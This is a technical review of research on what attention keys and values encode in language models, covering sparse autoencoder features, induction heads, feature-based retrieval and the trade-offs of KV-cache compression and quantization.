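Ma and colleagues ran ten short texts through Yi-6B, including ambiguous sentences and code, and recorded which features of their key SAEs were active on which tokens. They propose that keys encode short word patterns in early layers, grammatical structure in middle layers and specific meanings in late layers. These are the main features behind that proposal:

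| Layer | Feature | Tokens and activations | Proposed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3655 | "of" 6.06, "Paris" 5.59 | Word sequences such as "City of" |
| 16 | 3012 | "of" 10.62, "and" 11.50, "the" 9.88, comma in code 10.50 | Grammatical structure |
| 16 | 2430 | "of" 9.75, "wrote" 10.25, "to" 10.44, comma in code 9.06 | Grammatical structure |
| 30 | 1556 | "river" 8.69, "went" 8.19 | Location or nature; action or movement |
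| 30 | 2193 | "water" 7.16 | Liquid or object |
| 30 | 948 | "money" 9.00 | Finance or value |

The interpretations of the features in layers 2 and 16 only partly fit the examples. In "The capital of France is Paris", the word "Paris" follows "is", so feature 3655 can't be responding to a sequence like "City of" there. The two layer-16 features are active mostly on function words, such as "of" and "the", and on commas in code, which suggests they represent something grammatical. But feature 2430 is also active on "wrote", and features that respond to so many common tokens may respond to nearly all of them.

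Ma and colleagues also describe layer-16 features that stay active across an entire sentence, and suggest that these broadcast grammatical information to later tokens. A feature in the keys cannot do this if it is equally active at every token, because adding the same vector to every key leaves the attention weights unchanged. If RoPE rotates the keys afterwards, the shared vector can shift attention towards some distances, but it still carries no information about grammar.

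At layer 30, the researchers compared "He sat on the river bank and watched the water" with "He went to the bank to deposit some money". They conclude that the SAE separates the two meanings of "bank", but the activations they list are for other words. Feature 2193 is active on "water" and feature 948 on "money", and these words would probably have different features even if the model ignored the meaning of "bank". In the finance sentence, the researchers also link features 1946 and 1901 to "deposit" and "money". They name features 1303 and 1200 for the river sentence but don't link them to a particular token.

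Word order is also a problem, because the key at "bank" depends only on "bank" and the words before it. In the finance sentence, those words are "He went to the", so the key can't reflect "deposit" or "money". It may still reflect the financial meaning more than the river one, because "went to the bank" usually refers to a financial bank. A fairer test would put the clue first in both sentences, as in "She took her money to the bank" and "She followed the river to the bank", and compare the features active at "bank" itself.

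Ma and colleagues also label features loosely. Feature 1556 is the most active feature on both "river" and "went", and they label it as location in one case and movement in the other. Ten texts are too few to settle what a feature responds to, and they report no experiment in which they remove a single feature. These examples don't establish that keys change with depth in the way Ma and colleagues propose, although the proposal may well be right.

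### Position and the preceding word

The evidence is clearer for heads whose behaviour researchers already understood. In a two-week project described in *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, Farrell trained separate SAEs on the keys and queries of such heads in GPT-2 small and in a two-layer model without feed-forward blocks.

One head in the two-layer model attends to the previous token. For this head, Farrell used SAEs with 256 features each and texts of 128 tokens, and almost every feature represented a single position. For most features, the 2,000 tokens on which the feature was most active, out of 500,000, were all at the same position in their texts. The query feature for position 40 had its largest dot product with the key feature for position 39. Matches like this let a head find the previous token without using any information about words.

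About ten features did depend on the token. One key feature was active on beginnings of words, such as "scr" and "gr", and it matched a query feature for endings such as "ist" and "er", so the head may also help join the pieces of a word. In GPT-2 small, the features of a previous-token head were less sharp, and each covered 10 to 20 positions. Farrell varied the dictionary size, sparsity penalty and training length but did not get sharper features, and could not tell whether sharper ones exist.

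The two-layer model also has an induction head, whose query features typically represent the current token and whose key features represent the previous token. For example, one key feature is active after a comma, and another after "is", "are" or "become". This matches the standard account of induction, in which the key at "Sally" in "Aunt Sally" contains information about "Aunt".

Farrell tested one of these features with the text "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D". The model splits the surname into "D", "urs" and "ley", so the induction head should find the earlier "urs" and predict it again.

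| Key at the earlier "urs" | Probability of "urs" as the next token |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 |
| SAE reconstruction with all features | 0.88 |
| Without the feature for "follows D" | 0.008 |
| With only that feature | 0.78 |

Around 100 features are active on a typical key in this head, yet one of them accounts for most of the prediction. Farrell then gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens, including "D", repeated twice, and subtracted the same feature from the keys in the first half. This hurt the model's prediction of the token after "D" much more than its predictions after other tokens, so the effect is specific to "D".

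The experiment is easy to interpret for two reasons. Removing a key feature changes only whether the head attends to a token, not what it reads from that token. The head is also in the model's last layer, so no later head could make up for the loss. Farrell's results for GPT-2 small are weaker. With reconstructed keys and queries, an induction head gave the earlier "urs" only 0.13 of its attention, compared with 0.63 in the original model.

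Farrell also looked briefly at a GPT-2 head that copies names, using the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The strongest key feature at "Mary" represents first names, and the strongest query feature at the final "to" is active when first names have appeared earlier. These two features had the largest dot product of all the active pairs. The same pair also had the largest dot product at both occurrences of "John", so it explains why the head attends to names but not why it attends more to "Mary" than to "John".

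### Meaning

A feature for first names represents more than position and spelling. In the Aunt Sally case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model's answer depended on a more specific key feature, one for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues found that information about "Aunt" reached the key at "Sally" through heads in earlier layers, which attended from "Sally" back to "Aunt" and wrote a feature at "Sally" marking the previous token as "Aunt".

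Farrell's previous-token head did this kind of job using position. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the relevant heads' attention scores came mostly from a query feature for first names and a key feature for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." The analysis left out position, so these heads may use it too. A text with several titles and names would presumably require both the features and position, because each name has to be linked to the nearest title.

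The heads that complete the sentence then used the aunt-and-uncle feature to help find "Sally". Weakening this feature on the key side made the model predict other aunts' names, so the edit stopped it from finding the right name in the text but not from predicting an aunt's name. Because the features come from SAEs on the residual stream, the experiment shows that the key matrix reads this meaning and that attention depends on it. An SAE trained on the keys might divide the same information into different features.

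Kamath and colleagues found key-side features with other meanings. Given the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", the model answers "grand", or "big". Weakening adjective features on the key side of the heads involved made this answer less likely, though weakening features for opposites on the query side had a larger effect. In a question about whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two were compatible, and others when they were not. In both groups, the attention scores came from colour features in the query and banana features in the key. Replacing yellow with red in the queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". This tests the match between colour and fruit, but not the key by itself.

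SAEs are not the only way to find meaning in keys. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* studies heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. The method averages the product of query and key over many examples, once for items in the category and once for all others, and takes the difference:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[\,q k^{\top} \mid \text{in the category}\,\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\,q k^{\top} \mid \text{not in the category}\,\big]$$

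Whatever the two groups of keys have in common cancels out in $\Delta C$. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the strongest remaining directions, which distinguish the category. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each needed only one direction. When the researchers projected keys from 13 categories onto such directions, related categories, such as countries, states and cities, lay close together.

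They then swapped this five-dimensional part of the keys between two items of different categories, leaving the rest of the keys unchanged. Much of the attention moved from one item to the other, while swapping five random dimensions had far less effect. Some attention did not move, so the keys must contain other information that these heads use.

In heads that track which object is in which box, the same method found that two or three dimensions of the key encoded the order in which the object-box pairs appeared in the text, and nine or ten encoded which object it was. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention from the correct box to another. The method's main limitation is that researchers must choose in advance which distinction to look for, so it can confirm that a key contains a category but can't list everything in the key.

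Decomposing a head's weights avoids that limitation. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits each head's $W_{QK}$ into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side, and ranks the pairs by strength. A language model then labels each direction from the texts that activate it. In one head of Llama 3.2-1B, the query direction of a strong pair responds to words about festivals, and its key direction responds to months, holidays and seasonal events. Removing this pair weakened the head's attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween".

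The removal is stronger evidence than the labels because, as Cho and colleagues point out, automatic labelling can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions. Other key directions represent spelling more than meaning. One responds to the word "he", and another, in an early layer, responds to "pre" and "post" as parts of words.

Keys can also encode grammatical patterns. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weight matrices of a four-layer model into simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. The method trains these parts so that the model needs only a few of them on any text and still works when the others are removed, even if an adversary chooses which ones. In the second layer, a part of the query matrix responds to some copula verbs, such as forms of "be". Together with a part of the key matrix, it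 detects "it" followed by such a verb, which helps the model distinguish sentences like "it is raining" from "there is a problem". These parts usually span several heads, so studying one head at a time may split up a pattern that works across heads.

### Finding relevant passages with key features

If key features encode meaning, they should be useful for finding the passages of a long text that answer a question. Ma and colleagues tested this with *S3-Attention*, their system for retrieving passages by shared key and query features, on nine sets of questions and summarisation tasks. They compared it with keyword search and with a separate retrieval model, and these are the average scores:

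| Text given to the model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages with matching features | 22.60 | 17.50 | 20.60 |
| Passages from keyword search | 24.25 | 18.80 | 22.72 |
| Passages from a retrieval model | 25.04 | 19.17 | 23.19 |
| Features and keywords combined | 24.87 | 18.80 | 23.24 |
| Full text | 25.01 | 18.92 | 23.40 |

Key and query features alone gave the lowest score in all three models. In the earlier test, they had found the answer slightly more often than keyword search, so the rest of the text they retrieved was probably less useful. The combined system scores nearly as well as the full text, but it also keeps the beginning and end of each document, and for Qwen2-7B it does no better than keywords alone. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the features are unreliable on their own and may miss rare names.

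A comparison of layers suggests that much of this retrieval is word matching. In Llama, features from the first layer alone scored 45.7 on one set of questions, compared with 45.4 for features from four layers. A first-layer key is computed from the token's own embedding, before attention has brought in any context, so its features can distinguish words but not senses of the same word. Using four layers raised the score from 21.4 to 22.8 on questions about scientific papers, but lowered it from 27.8 to 26.4 on another set.

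The system is also a strict test of key features because it counts only exact matches between features. A real attention head can match a query feature for "pumpkin" with a key feature for holidays, so poor retrieval in this system doesn't show that the keys lack the relevant meaning.

### What values contain

Ma and colleagues describe two value features at layer 16 of Yi-6B. Feature 1123 is active on "bank" in a sentence about a river (activation 1.59) and on "deposit" in a sentence about finance (1.68). It is more active on the "X" of "SpaceX" (2.22) and on "system" in "system of government" (2.23). They interpret it as a general carrier for important entities. Feature 443 is active on "sat" (1.91) and "went" (1.94), and they interpret it as tracking the main verb or action.

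Feature 1123 doesn't respond only to entities, since "deposit" is a verb in the finance sentence. "Sat" and "went" both come right after "He" at the start of a sentence, so feature 443 could just as well represent an early position or the word after a pronoun. Moving the verb later in the sentence or replacing "He" with a longer subject could help tell these possibilities apart.

Ma and colleagues contrast these recurring features with those in their layer-30 keys, which they say use separate features for different contexts. They conclude that keys select and values combine. But the features they compare come from different layers. Features 3012 and 2430 in their layer-16 keys also recur across unrelated texts, so the contrast may have more to do with layer depth than with the difference between keys and values.

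Very few studies look directly at value features. Farrell suggested an SAE on values as a next step, and *S3-Attention* leaves values to future work. The weight decomposition by Cho and colleagues also covers the value side, where its directions show what kinds of token a head reads most strongly. In the head that attends to holidays, the two strongest value directions respond to Christmas and to Halloween. In the early head with a key direction for "pre" and "post", the strongest value direction responds to phrases about when something starts or how long it lasts. A head's key and value directions can therefore respond to different aspects of the same topic.

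*Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) reports on models in which the last third of the layers compute values directly from the token's original embedding. These values contain no information about context, yet they improved the model's predictions more than the other variants did. Adding the ordinary values back helped little. The models did better when each of these layers had its own projection of the embedding than when all of them shared one, so different layers seem to use different information about the same token.

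This suggests that the most useful content of values in deep layers is the identity of the token, and that context matters more in other parts of the model. Values in ordinary models may still carry much context, because they are computed from a residual stream full of it, whereas the modified models adapted to context-free values during training.

### Features in the weighted sum of values

Before anyone had described features of single values, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention-weighted sums of values, concatenated across all heads in a layer (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). They covered every layer of GPT-2 small and one layer each of Gemma-2B and a small two-layer model. In GPT-2 small, typically 15 to 20 features were active at a time. They inspected 30 random features per layer and judged an average of 80 per cent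 interpretable (range 60 to 97 per cent). For Gemma-2B, the figure was 66 per cent.

Three families of features appeared in all of the models studied. Induction features predict a particular next token because that token followed the current one earlier in the text. Local-context features indicate, for example, that the current sentence is a question, and high-level context features represent topics such as pets.

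One induction feature predicts "board". If a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", the feature becomes active at the second "black". A search of a million tokens found 68 cases that fit this pattern but didn't activate the feature. In many of these, another repeated sequence was a stronger guide to the next word. Keys and queries determine when the feature is active, by matching the second "black" to the token that followed the first. Its prediction comes from the value at "board". An SAE trained on single values would not find a feature with this condition, because the value at "board" is the same whether or not "black" appears again.

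Features of the sum can therefore reveal differences in where heads attend. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in its sixth layer that appear to do the same thing. The features of one suggested that it continues a sequence only after at least two matching tokens. When Kissane and colleagues replaced one of the two matching tokens in such examples, that head's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's was still 0.43.

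Attention outputs can also carry information about how words are arranged. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, later heads depend on information about which name appears twice. Earlier work had found that heads pass on some signal about position but had not identified it. Three SAE features suggested that the signal is whether the repeated name originally came before or after "and". A test of this replaced attention outputs with ones from altered sentences. When the altered sentences had different names and added filler text but kept the order around "and", the model retained 93 per cent of its preference for the correct name. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it retained 43 per cent.

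Kissane and colleagues also examined the ten features most closely tied to each of the model's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90 per cent of heads do at least two different things. The features were mostly about single words and word pairs in the first four layers, became more abstract in the middle layers, and returned mainly to grammar and word completion in the last. Ma and colleagues propose a similar shift from words to more abstract features for keys in Yi-6B, but they propose that the last layer they examined contains the most specific meanings. The two studies looked at different models and different vectors, so neither result rules out the other.

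### How common meaning is in routing

Most of the examples of meaning in keys come from heads that researchers chose because they looked interesting. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* instead covers all features of residual-stream SAEs in two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. It treats each feature as if it were a token and uses the next layer's weights to calculate how much attention each feature would give to each of the others. A feature counts as a key hub if, in some head, the ten features that attend to it most give it more than a quarter of their attention on average.

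Every layer contained key hubs. To test whether they matter on real text, the researchers removed a hub from the residual stream at the token where it was most active and measured how much attention the token received. For comparison, they instead removed another feature of similar size that was active at the same token. Removing the hub had the larger effect in 88 to 98 per cent of pairs, typically 9 to 37 times as large. Individual features can therefore make a token attract attention, though most hubs do so only in a few heads.

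At first sight, the study also suggests that meaning plays a smaller part in attention. In most layers of the Gemma models and in the later layers of Llama, features that the researchers classify as semantic were less involved in attention than other features. They were more involved only in Llama's early layers, where they mostly recognise input words.

However, the definition of "semantic" here is narrow. The ten words most closely linked to a feature must have similar spellings and similar embeddings, as with "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust", and the feature must favour a small set of words. A feature for names of aunts and uncles would probably fail, because "Sally" and "Margaret" are spelled so differently. The result suggests that features for a single word play a limited role in directing attention, but it doesn't rule out a larger role for broader categories. Some heads attend by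 position alone, but a head can attend to fruits, holidays or aunts as categories only if the keys contain that meaning.

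## Are keys sparser than values?

Keys seem to be sparser than values in deep layers, where a few learned features or directions describe a key better than they describe a value. The evidence for this difference comes from a handful of models, and in early layers values compress about as well as keys. A small error in a key also often does more damage than an equally small error in a value, so keys are not easier to store in every respect.

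### Rebuilding vectors from a few features

Ma and colleagues used their SAEs to rebuild a vector from its K largest features, for K from 1 to 128, and measured the cosine similarity between the vector and its reconstruction. The similarity is 1 when both point in the same direction. If the reconstruction also has the best possible length, a cosine of $c$ leaves a share $1 - c^2$ of the vector's squared length unexplained. The last column below gives this share for K = 8.

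| Vector | Cosine, K = 8 | Cosine, K = 16 | Unexplained, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, layer 2 value | 0.862 | not given | 26% |
| Yi-6B, layer 16 key | 0.81 or over 0.86 | not given | 34% or 26% |
| Yi-6B, layer 30 key | 0.84 | not given | 29% |
| Yi-6B, layer 30 value | 0.658 | 0.767 | 57% |
| Mistral-7B, layer 30 value | 0.728 | 0.808 | 47% |

At layer 30 of Yi-6B, the fraction that eight features leave unexplained is about twice as large for values as for keys. Values at that layer require nearly 32 features to reach the cosine similarity that layer-2 values reach with eight.

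Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to what each vector does. A token usually has one meaning in its context, so a few features are enough for its key. Early values mostly copy the token's identity, which is also simple. Deep values, in their account, are dense "payloads" that help form the model's prediction, so they have to encode several candidates for the next token at once. They therefore recommend 8 features for keys and for shallow layers, and 16 for deep values.

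Layer-2 values don't fit a general contrast between sparse keys and dense values. They are at least as easy to reconstruct as layer-30 keys, although they already supply the content that heads read. The figure for layer-16 keys is also uncertain, since it is about 0.81 in the text but more than 0.86 in a figure caption. If the text is correct, layer-16 keys are harder to reconstruct than layer-2 values, but if the caption is correct, the two are about equal.

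No experiment has linked the extra features in deep values to candidates for the next token. Ma and colleagues suggest that features 9 to 16 capture shades of meaning such as tone or grammatical mood, but they give no examples. The earlier result, for models whose deep values depend only on the token's embedding, suggests that the extra features encode the token's identity instead. Depth alone can't explain why values are denser than keys, since the keys at layer 30 come from the same residual stream as the values.

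Ma and colleagues call K = 8 a "semantic elbow" because the curve for keys flattens after it. Some flattening is inevitable when an SAE adds its largest features first, so the elbow doesn't show that a key contains about eight meaningful components.

The cosine may also overstate how well the features describe keys. An SAE adds the same bias vector to every reconstruction, and this can capture what all the keys have in common. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *SD-Cache* that each head's keys in Qwen3-4B cluster around their own centre. Suppose such a centre accounts for 60 per cent of a typical key's squared length. The bias alone then gives a cosine of 0.77. To raise it to 0.84, the features have to explain only about a quarter of the remaining variation, which is what distinguishes one token from another. Measuring the cosine at K = 0 would show how much of the reported value comes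 from the bias, but Ma and colleagues start at K = 1.

### Does dropping features remove noise?

Ma and colleagues also put the reconstructed vectors back into the models and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table gives their results, with accuracy averaged over five question-answering tests.

| Model and layer | Perplexity, K = 128 | K = 32 | K = 8 | Change in accuracy from K = 128 to K = 8 |
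|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, layer 16 | 5.245 | 5.160 | 5.149 | +0.4 points |
| Yi-9B, layer 28 | 5.132 | 5.113 | 5.106 | +0.5 points |
| Mistral-7B, layer 16 | 5.260 | 5.245 | 5.242 | −1.1 points |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 22 | 5.301 | 5.293 | 5.272 | −0.8 points |

Perplexity fell slightly in every model as features were dropped. Ma and colleagues conclude that the lower-ranked features contain noise that interferes with attention. If so, accuracy should also improve, but it fell in two of the four models.

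Perplexity may have improved because the researchers trained the SAEs on WikiText-2 and measured perplexity on its test portion. An SAE with few active features pulls each vector towards patterns that are common in Wikipedia articles, which could help a model predict more Wikipedia articles without removing any noise. Running the same test on code or conversation would distinguish this effect from noise removal.

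The meaning of K = 128 is also unclear. Ma and colleagues describe it both as the original model and as a "full-rank reconstruction". These differ, because an SAE with 128 of its 4,096 features active still makes errors. They trained the SAE with 32 active features, so features ranked 33 to 128 were never used in reconstructions during training. If the baseline includes them, its higher perplexity may come from the SAE rather than from noise in the keys.

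The table lists only one layer for each model, and these models have at least 32. Other layers can make up for damage to one layer. In the GPT-2 experiments with bilinear dictionaries, even removing a layer's entire attention pattern did fairly little harm. A small change in perplexity is therefore weak evidence that eight features are enough, and it doesn't measure the effect of compressing every layer at once.

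These results don't support the dual budget either. According to the text, K = 16 gives slightly lower perplexity than K = 8, but the table has no results for K = 16 and shows the lowest perplexity at K = 8 for every model. The table also doesn't separate keys from values.

### How much memory a sparse code saves

Ma and colleagues state that keeping 16 features instead of 128 numbers compresses the cache by 96 per cent. The actual saving is smaller. Sixteen is 12.5 per cent of 128, so counting only the coefficients would save 87.5 per cent. The cache also has to record which features the coefficients belong to, and identifying one of 4,096 features takes 12 bits. With 16-bit numbers, the two sizes are

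$$128 \times 16 = 2{,}048 \text{ bits}, \qquad 16 \times (16 + 12) = 448 \text{ bits}$$

The sparse code therefore saves about 78 per cent. With 8 features it takes 224 bits and saves 89 per cent. A cache with 8 features per key and 16 per value saves about 84 per cent overall. A saving of 96 per cent would leave 82 bits per vector, too few for three features.

The dictionary also takes up memory. Its 4,096 directions of 128 numbers fill about 1 megabyte. At 16 features per vector, each stored vector saves 200 bytes, so the savings exceed the dictionary's size after about 5,200 vectors. The same dictionary can be used across conversations, so its size matters mainly for short texts on small devices.

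Measurements from working systems come close to this calculation. Like Lexico, the 2024 method it builds on, *FAD-KV* compresses keys and values with learned dictionaries. In Llama-3.1-8B, with 16 dictionary entries per vector, the cache for one text shrank by 72 per cent, from 0.142 to 0.040 gigabytes. In Llama-3.2-3B, with 8 entries per vector, it shrank by roughly 85 per cent, from 0.124 to about 0.02 gigabytes.

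Both systems use a different encoder from an SAE, which scores all its features in one step. Lexico uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects the dictionary entry closest to the vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. It recalculates all the coefficients after each selection. This accounts for redundant entries, but it requires searching the whole dictionary for every entry selected. *FAD-KV* speeds up the search by first shortlisting 256 of the 4,096 entries. In one test, the shortlist contained 86 per cent of the entries that the full search would have chosen.

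The results for Lexico also show the risk of judging a dictionary only on text like its training data. *FAD-KV* trained the dictionaries on Wikipedia articles, tested them on other tasks, and compared a fixed dictionary with one that gains a new entry whenever it rebuilds a vector badly. In Qwen3-4B, with 8 entries per vector, the growing dictionary raised the average score on retrieval tests with texts of about 8,000 tokens from 70.9 to 78.4 per cent, and accuracy on long reasoning problems from 14 to 26 per cent. Eight entries from a Wikipedia dictionary evidently miss information that these tasks need. In Llama-3.1-8B, with 16 entries per vector and a larger dictionary, growth made much less difference on the reasoning problems.

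*FAD-KV* keeps the dictionary at a fixed size and replaces an unused entry when the error exceeds 50 per cent of the vector's length for keys or 70 per cent for values. These limits correspond to cosines of about 0.87 and 0.71 between the original and rebuilt vectors. The looser limit for values may mean that values are harder to rebuild or that errors in them matter less. The researchers tuned the limits on a small set of examples and don't say which explanation is right.

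### Measurements without sparse autoencoders

An SAE might reconstruct keys well because of how it was trained, so measurements that don't use an SAE are a useful check. Chen and colleagues counted how many directions account for 90 per cent of the variance in keys and values within each head of Qwen3-4B. They took values and pre-RoPE keys from 12 documents, subtracted each document's average vector, and ranked the directions by how much the vectors varied along them. The median across the 288 heads was 43 of the 128 directions for keys and 77 for values. For random vectors spread evenly in all directions, the count was 103.

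The shared part of the keys cannot explain this difference, because the average was subtracted. The difference therefore supports the view that keys vary in fewer ways than values. But the result is a median over all layers, so it can't confirm that the gap grows with depth.

Low rank and sparsity are also different properties. A set of vectors has low rank if combinations of the same few directions approximate all of them. It is sparse if each vector uses only a few directions, which can differ from one vector to the next. Suppose every vector lies along one of the 128 coordinate axes, with all axes equally common. Each vector then needs only one feature, but capturing 90 per cent of the variance takes 116 directions. Values could therefore be sparse even though they need 77 directions, as long as different tokens use different directions. Conversely, keys that vary evenly along 43 directions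 would not be sparse at K = 8. Keys are simpler than values in both the SAE measurements, which concern sparsity, and the variance measurements, which concern rank.

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a third kind, redundancy between heads. The researchers used a linear map to predict each head's keys from the keys of other heads in the same or earlier layers, and did the same for values. Using five other heads, they predicted keys in Llama 3.1 8B with an average R² of 0.76. They then stored only half the heads and predicted the rest this way.

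| What was rebuilt in half the heads | Average accuracy on six mathematics tests | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.77% | |
| Keys | 34.80% | 1.97 points |
| Values | 32.47% | 4.30 points |
| Keys and values | 30.04% | 6.73 points |

Rebuilding values reduced accuracy more than twice as much as rebuilding keys did. The researchers found a likely reason in the training history of another model, OLMo-2. Early in training, the key matrices of different heads in a layer read almost entirely different directions of the residual stream. These directions overlapped more as training went on, while the directions read by the value matrices stayed almost separate.

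The advantage of keys depends on the text used to fit the linear maps. The figures above come from maps fitted on mathematics problems. With maps fitted on programming problems, the model solved 49.4 per cent of programming problems using rebuilt values and 45.7 per cent using rebuilt keys, compared with 58.4 per cent when neither was rebuilt. With maps fitted on psychology questions, rebuilt values also did slightly better on average across computer science, law, health and psychology. Rebuilt keys did better on the mathematics tests with all three sets of maps. The relationships between the values of different heads may therefore be strong within one subject but vary more between subjects than those between keys.

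### Do keys need more bits?

Quantization appears to give the opposite result. It saves memory by storing each number with fewer bits, typically 2 to 8 instead of 16, and several recent methods give keys more bits than values. *D-Quant* (2026) does so because it found keys more sensitive to rounding. *MiSTiQ* (2026) reports that shifting bits from values to keys can improve accuracy when the total stays the same. *RateQuant* (2026) calculates that keys should get 2.85 bits and values 2.15 when the average is 2.5 bits per number, but that the best split is nearly even, at 4.1 and 3.9, when the average is 4.

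The difference is much larger in a noise test. Gupta and Li (2026), in *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache*, added random noise to Qwen2.5-1.5B, scaled to 3 per cent of the typical size of the numbers in each layer. The model's most likely next token stayed the same in 99.2 per cent of cases when the noise was in the values, but in only 61.7 per cent when it was in the keys.

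Outliers probably explain part of this. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), a few coordinates of keys are very large and account for most of the quantization error, while attention values have less of this problem. Outliers also make the noise test harsher for keys. If one coordinate in 128 has size 100 and the others have size 1, the root-mean-square size is 8.9. Noise at 3 per cent of that is 0.27, more than a quarter of the size of an ordinary coordinate.

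The same problem arises when a quantizer uses one scale for a whole key. With four bits, it can store each coordinate as a whole number of steps from −7 to 7, so a key whose largest coordinate is 14 needs steps of size 2. Coordinates of 0.6 and −0.9 then both round to 0, and the information in them is lost. A per-channel quantizer gives each coordinate its own scale, shared by a group of tokens. A coordinate that ranges from −1 to 1 then has steps of about 0.14, however large the outlier coordinate is.

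Gupta and Li tested how much it matters whether keys or values get more bits in speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. They quantized only the small model's cache. The table shows how many percentage points better the small model did when keys got more bits than when values did.

| Test | Bits | One scale per key | One scale per coordinate |
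|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts accepted, average of six model pairs | 8 and 4 | +10.87 | −0.25 |
| Drafts accepted, Qwen2.5 only | 8 and 4 | +28.70 | −0.33 |
| Drafts accepted, Qwen2.5 only | 4 and 2 | +15.05 | −3.66 |
| Finding a password in a long text, Qwen2.5 only | 4 and 2 | +81.25 | +16.15 |

In the three tests run on Qwen2.5 alone, only the quantizer for keys changed. With a separate scale for each coordinate, the advantage of extra key bits disappeared in the drafting tests and shrank in the retrieval test. Gupta and Li conclude that keys do not need more precision than values in general, and that the best split of bits between them depends on the quantizer. They did not measure the outliers.

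*RateQuant* finds errors in keys three to four times as large as those in values, even with a separate scale for each key coordinate. These are squared errors, so the gap could partly reflect the larger numbers in keys. *RateQuant* also favors giving keys extra bits at low bit budgets, which conflicts with the drafting result for 4 and 2 bits but agrees with the retrieval result. At very low precision, whether keys need more bits than values seems to depend on the model and the task.

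### How a vector can be low-dimensional and still sensitive

Keys that vary along only a few directions may still need high precision along each of them. Suppose the keys of a head vary along one direction, so a single number describes each key. If two tokens have scores of 10 and 9, they receive 73 and 27 per cent of the attention. An error that shrinks the first key by 10 per cent lowers its score to 9, and the two tokens then receive equal attention. A 20 per cent error reverses the original weights. By contrast, if every value is wrong by at most 10 per cent of its length, the weighted sum changes by at most 10 per cent of the longest value's length, however many dimensions the values have.

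Laus and colleagues calculate how these errors combine. Let $\delta k_{jc}$ and $\delta v_{jc}$ be the errors in coordinate $c$ of the key and value at position $j$. If the errors are small, random and independent, the expected squared error in the head's output is approximately

$$\sum_{j,c} a_j^2\,\lVert W_O v_j - o\rVert^2\,\frac{q_c^2}{d}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\delta k_{jc}^2\big] \;+\; \sum_{j,c} a_j^2\,\lVert W_{O,c}\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\delta v_{jc}^2\big]$$

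Here $o$ is the correct output and $W_{O,c}$ is the column of the output matrix that multiplies coordinate $c$. Both terms depend on how much attention the token receives. The key term also depends on the query and on how much the token's contribution differs from the output, because shifting attention between tokens with similar values changes the output little.

The output of attention can be more sensitive to errors in one coordinate of the keys than to errors in the values, and less sensitive to errors in another. In the earlier example with the query (2, 0) and the values 5, 9 and 1, random errors in the values with an average square of $e^2$ add about $0.6\,e^2$ to the squared error of the output. Errors of the same size in the first coordinate of the keys add about $1.3\,e^2$, and errors in the second coordinate add nothing, because the query is zero there.

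Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B show a similar pattern. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) used gradients to estimate how strongly an error in each coordinate affects the model's predictions. In every layer, this sensitivity varied much more across key coordinates than across value coordinates. Key coordinates were also more strongly correlated with one another, as we would expect if keys vary along fewer directions. Both observations come from a single text of 2,048 tokens. *HeadQ* (2026) likewise argues for measuring the sensitivity of keys through the queries that read them.

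The memory a vector needs depends on both how many numbers must be stored and how many bits each one takes. If keys needed 43 numbers of 8 bits and values 77 numbers of 4 bits, a key would take 344 bits and a value 308, so the key would be slightly larger despite having fewer dimensions. These bit counts are only an illustration, but Laus and colleagues use the principle in their compression method. It converts keys and values into uncorrelated coordinates and gives more bits to those that vary most and affect the output most. The least important coordinates can get no bits. At about 5.8 times compression, the method's scores on nine tests were statistically indistinguishable from those of the uncompressed models for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

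Models are sensitive to errors in keys, which makes the small effects that Ma and colleagues report more surprising. Their SAE reconstructs layer-16 keys with a cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.86, so the error is 51 to 59 per cent of the key's length, yet perplexity in Yi-6B changed by less than 2 per cent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, noise of 3 per cent in the keys changed the most likely next token more than a third of the time. The SAE's errors may lie mostly in directions that have little effect on the keys' dot products with queries, or the other layers may have compensated because only one layer was changed. Reconstructing the keys in every layer, and comparing the result with random errors of the same size, would distinguish these explanations.

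## Could the features be an artefact of the method?

An SAE produces a dictionary of features for any set of vectors, so finding features in keys or values does not prove that the model computes with them. The features may reflect only patterns in the text. An SAE trained on one head may also capture only part of a function that several heads perform together. Simpler units might explain the model as well as the features do.

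### Readable features that the model may not use

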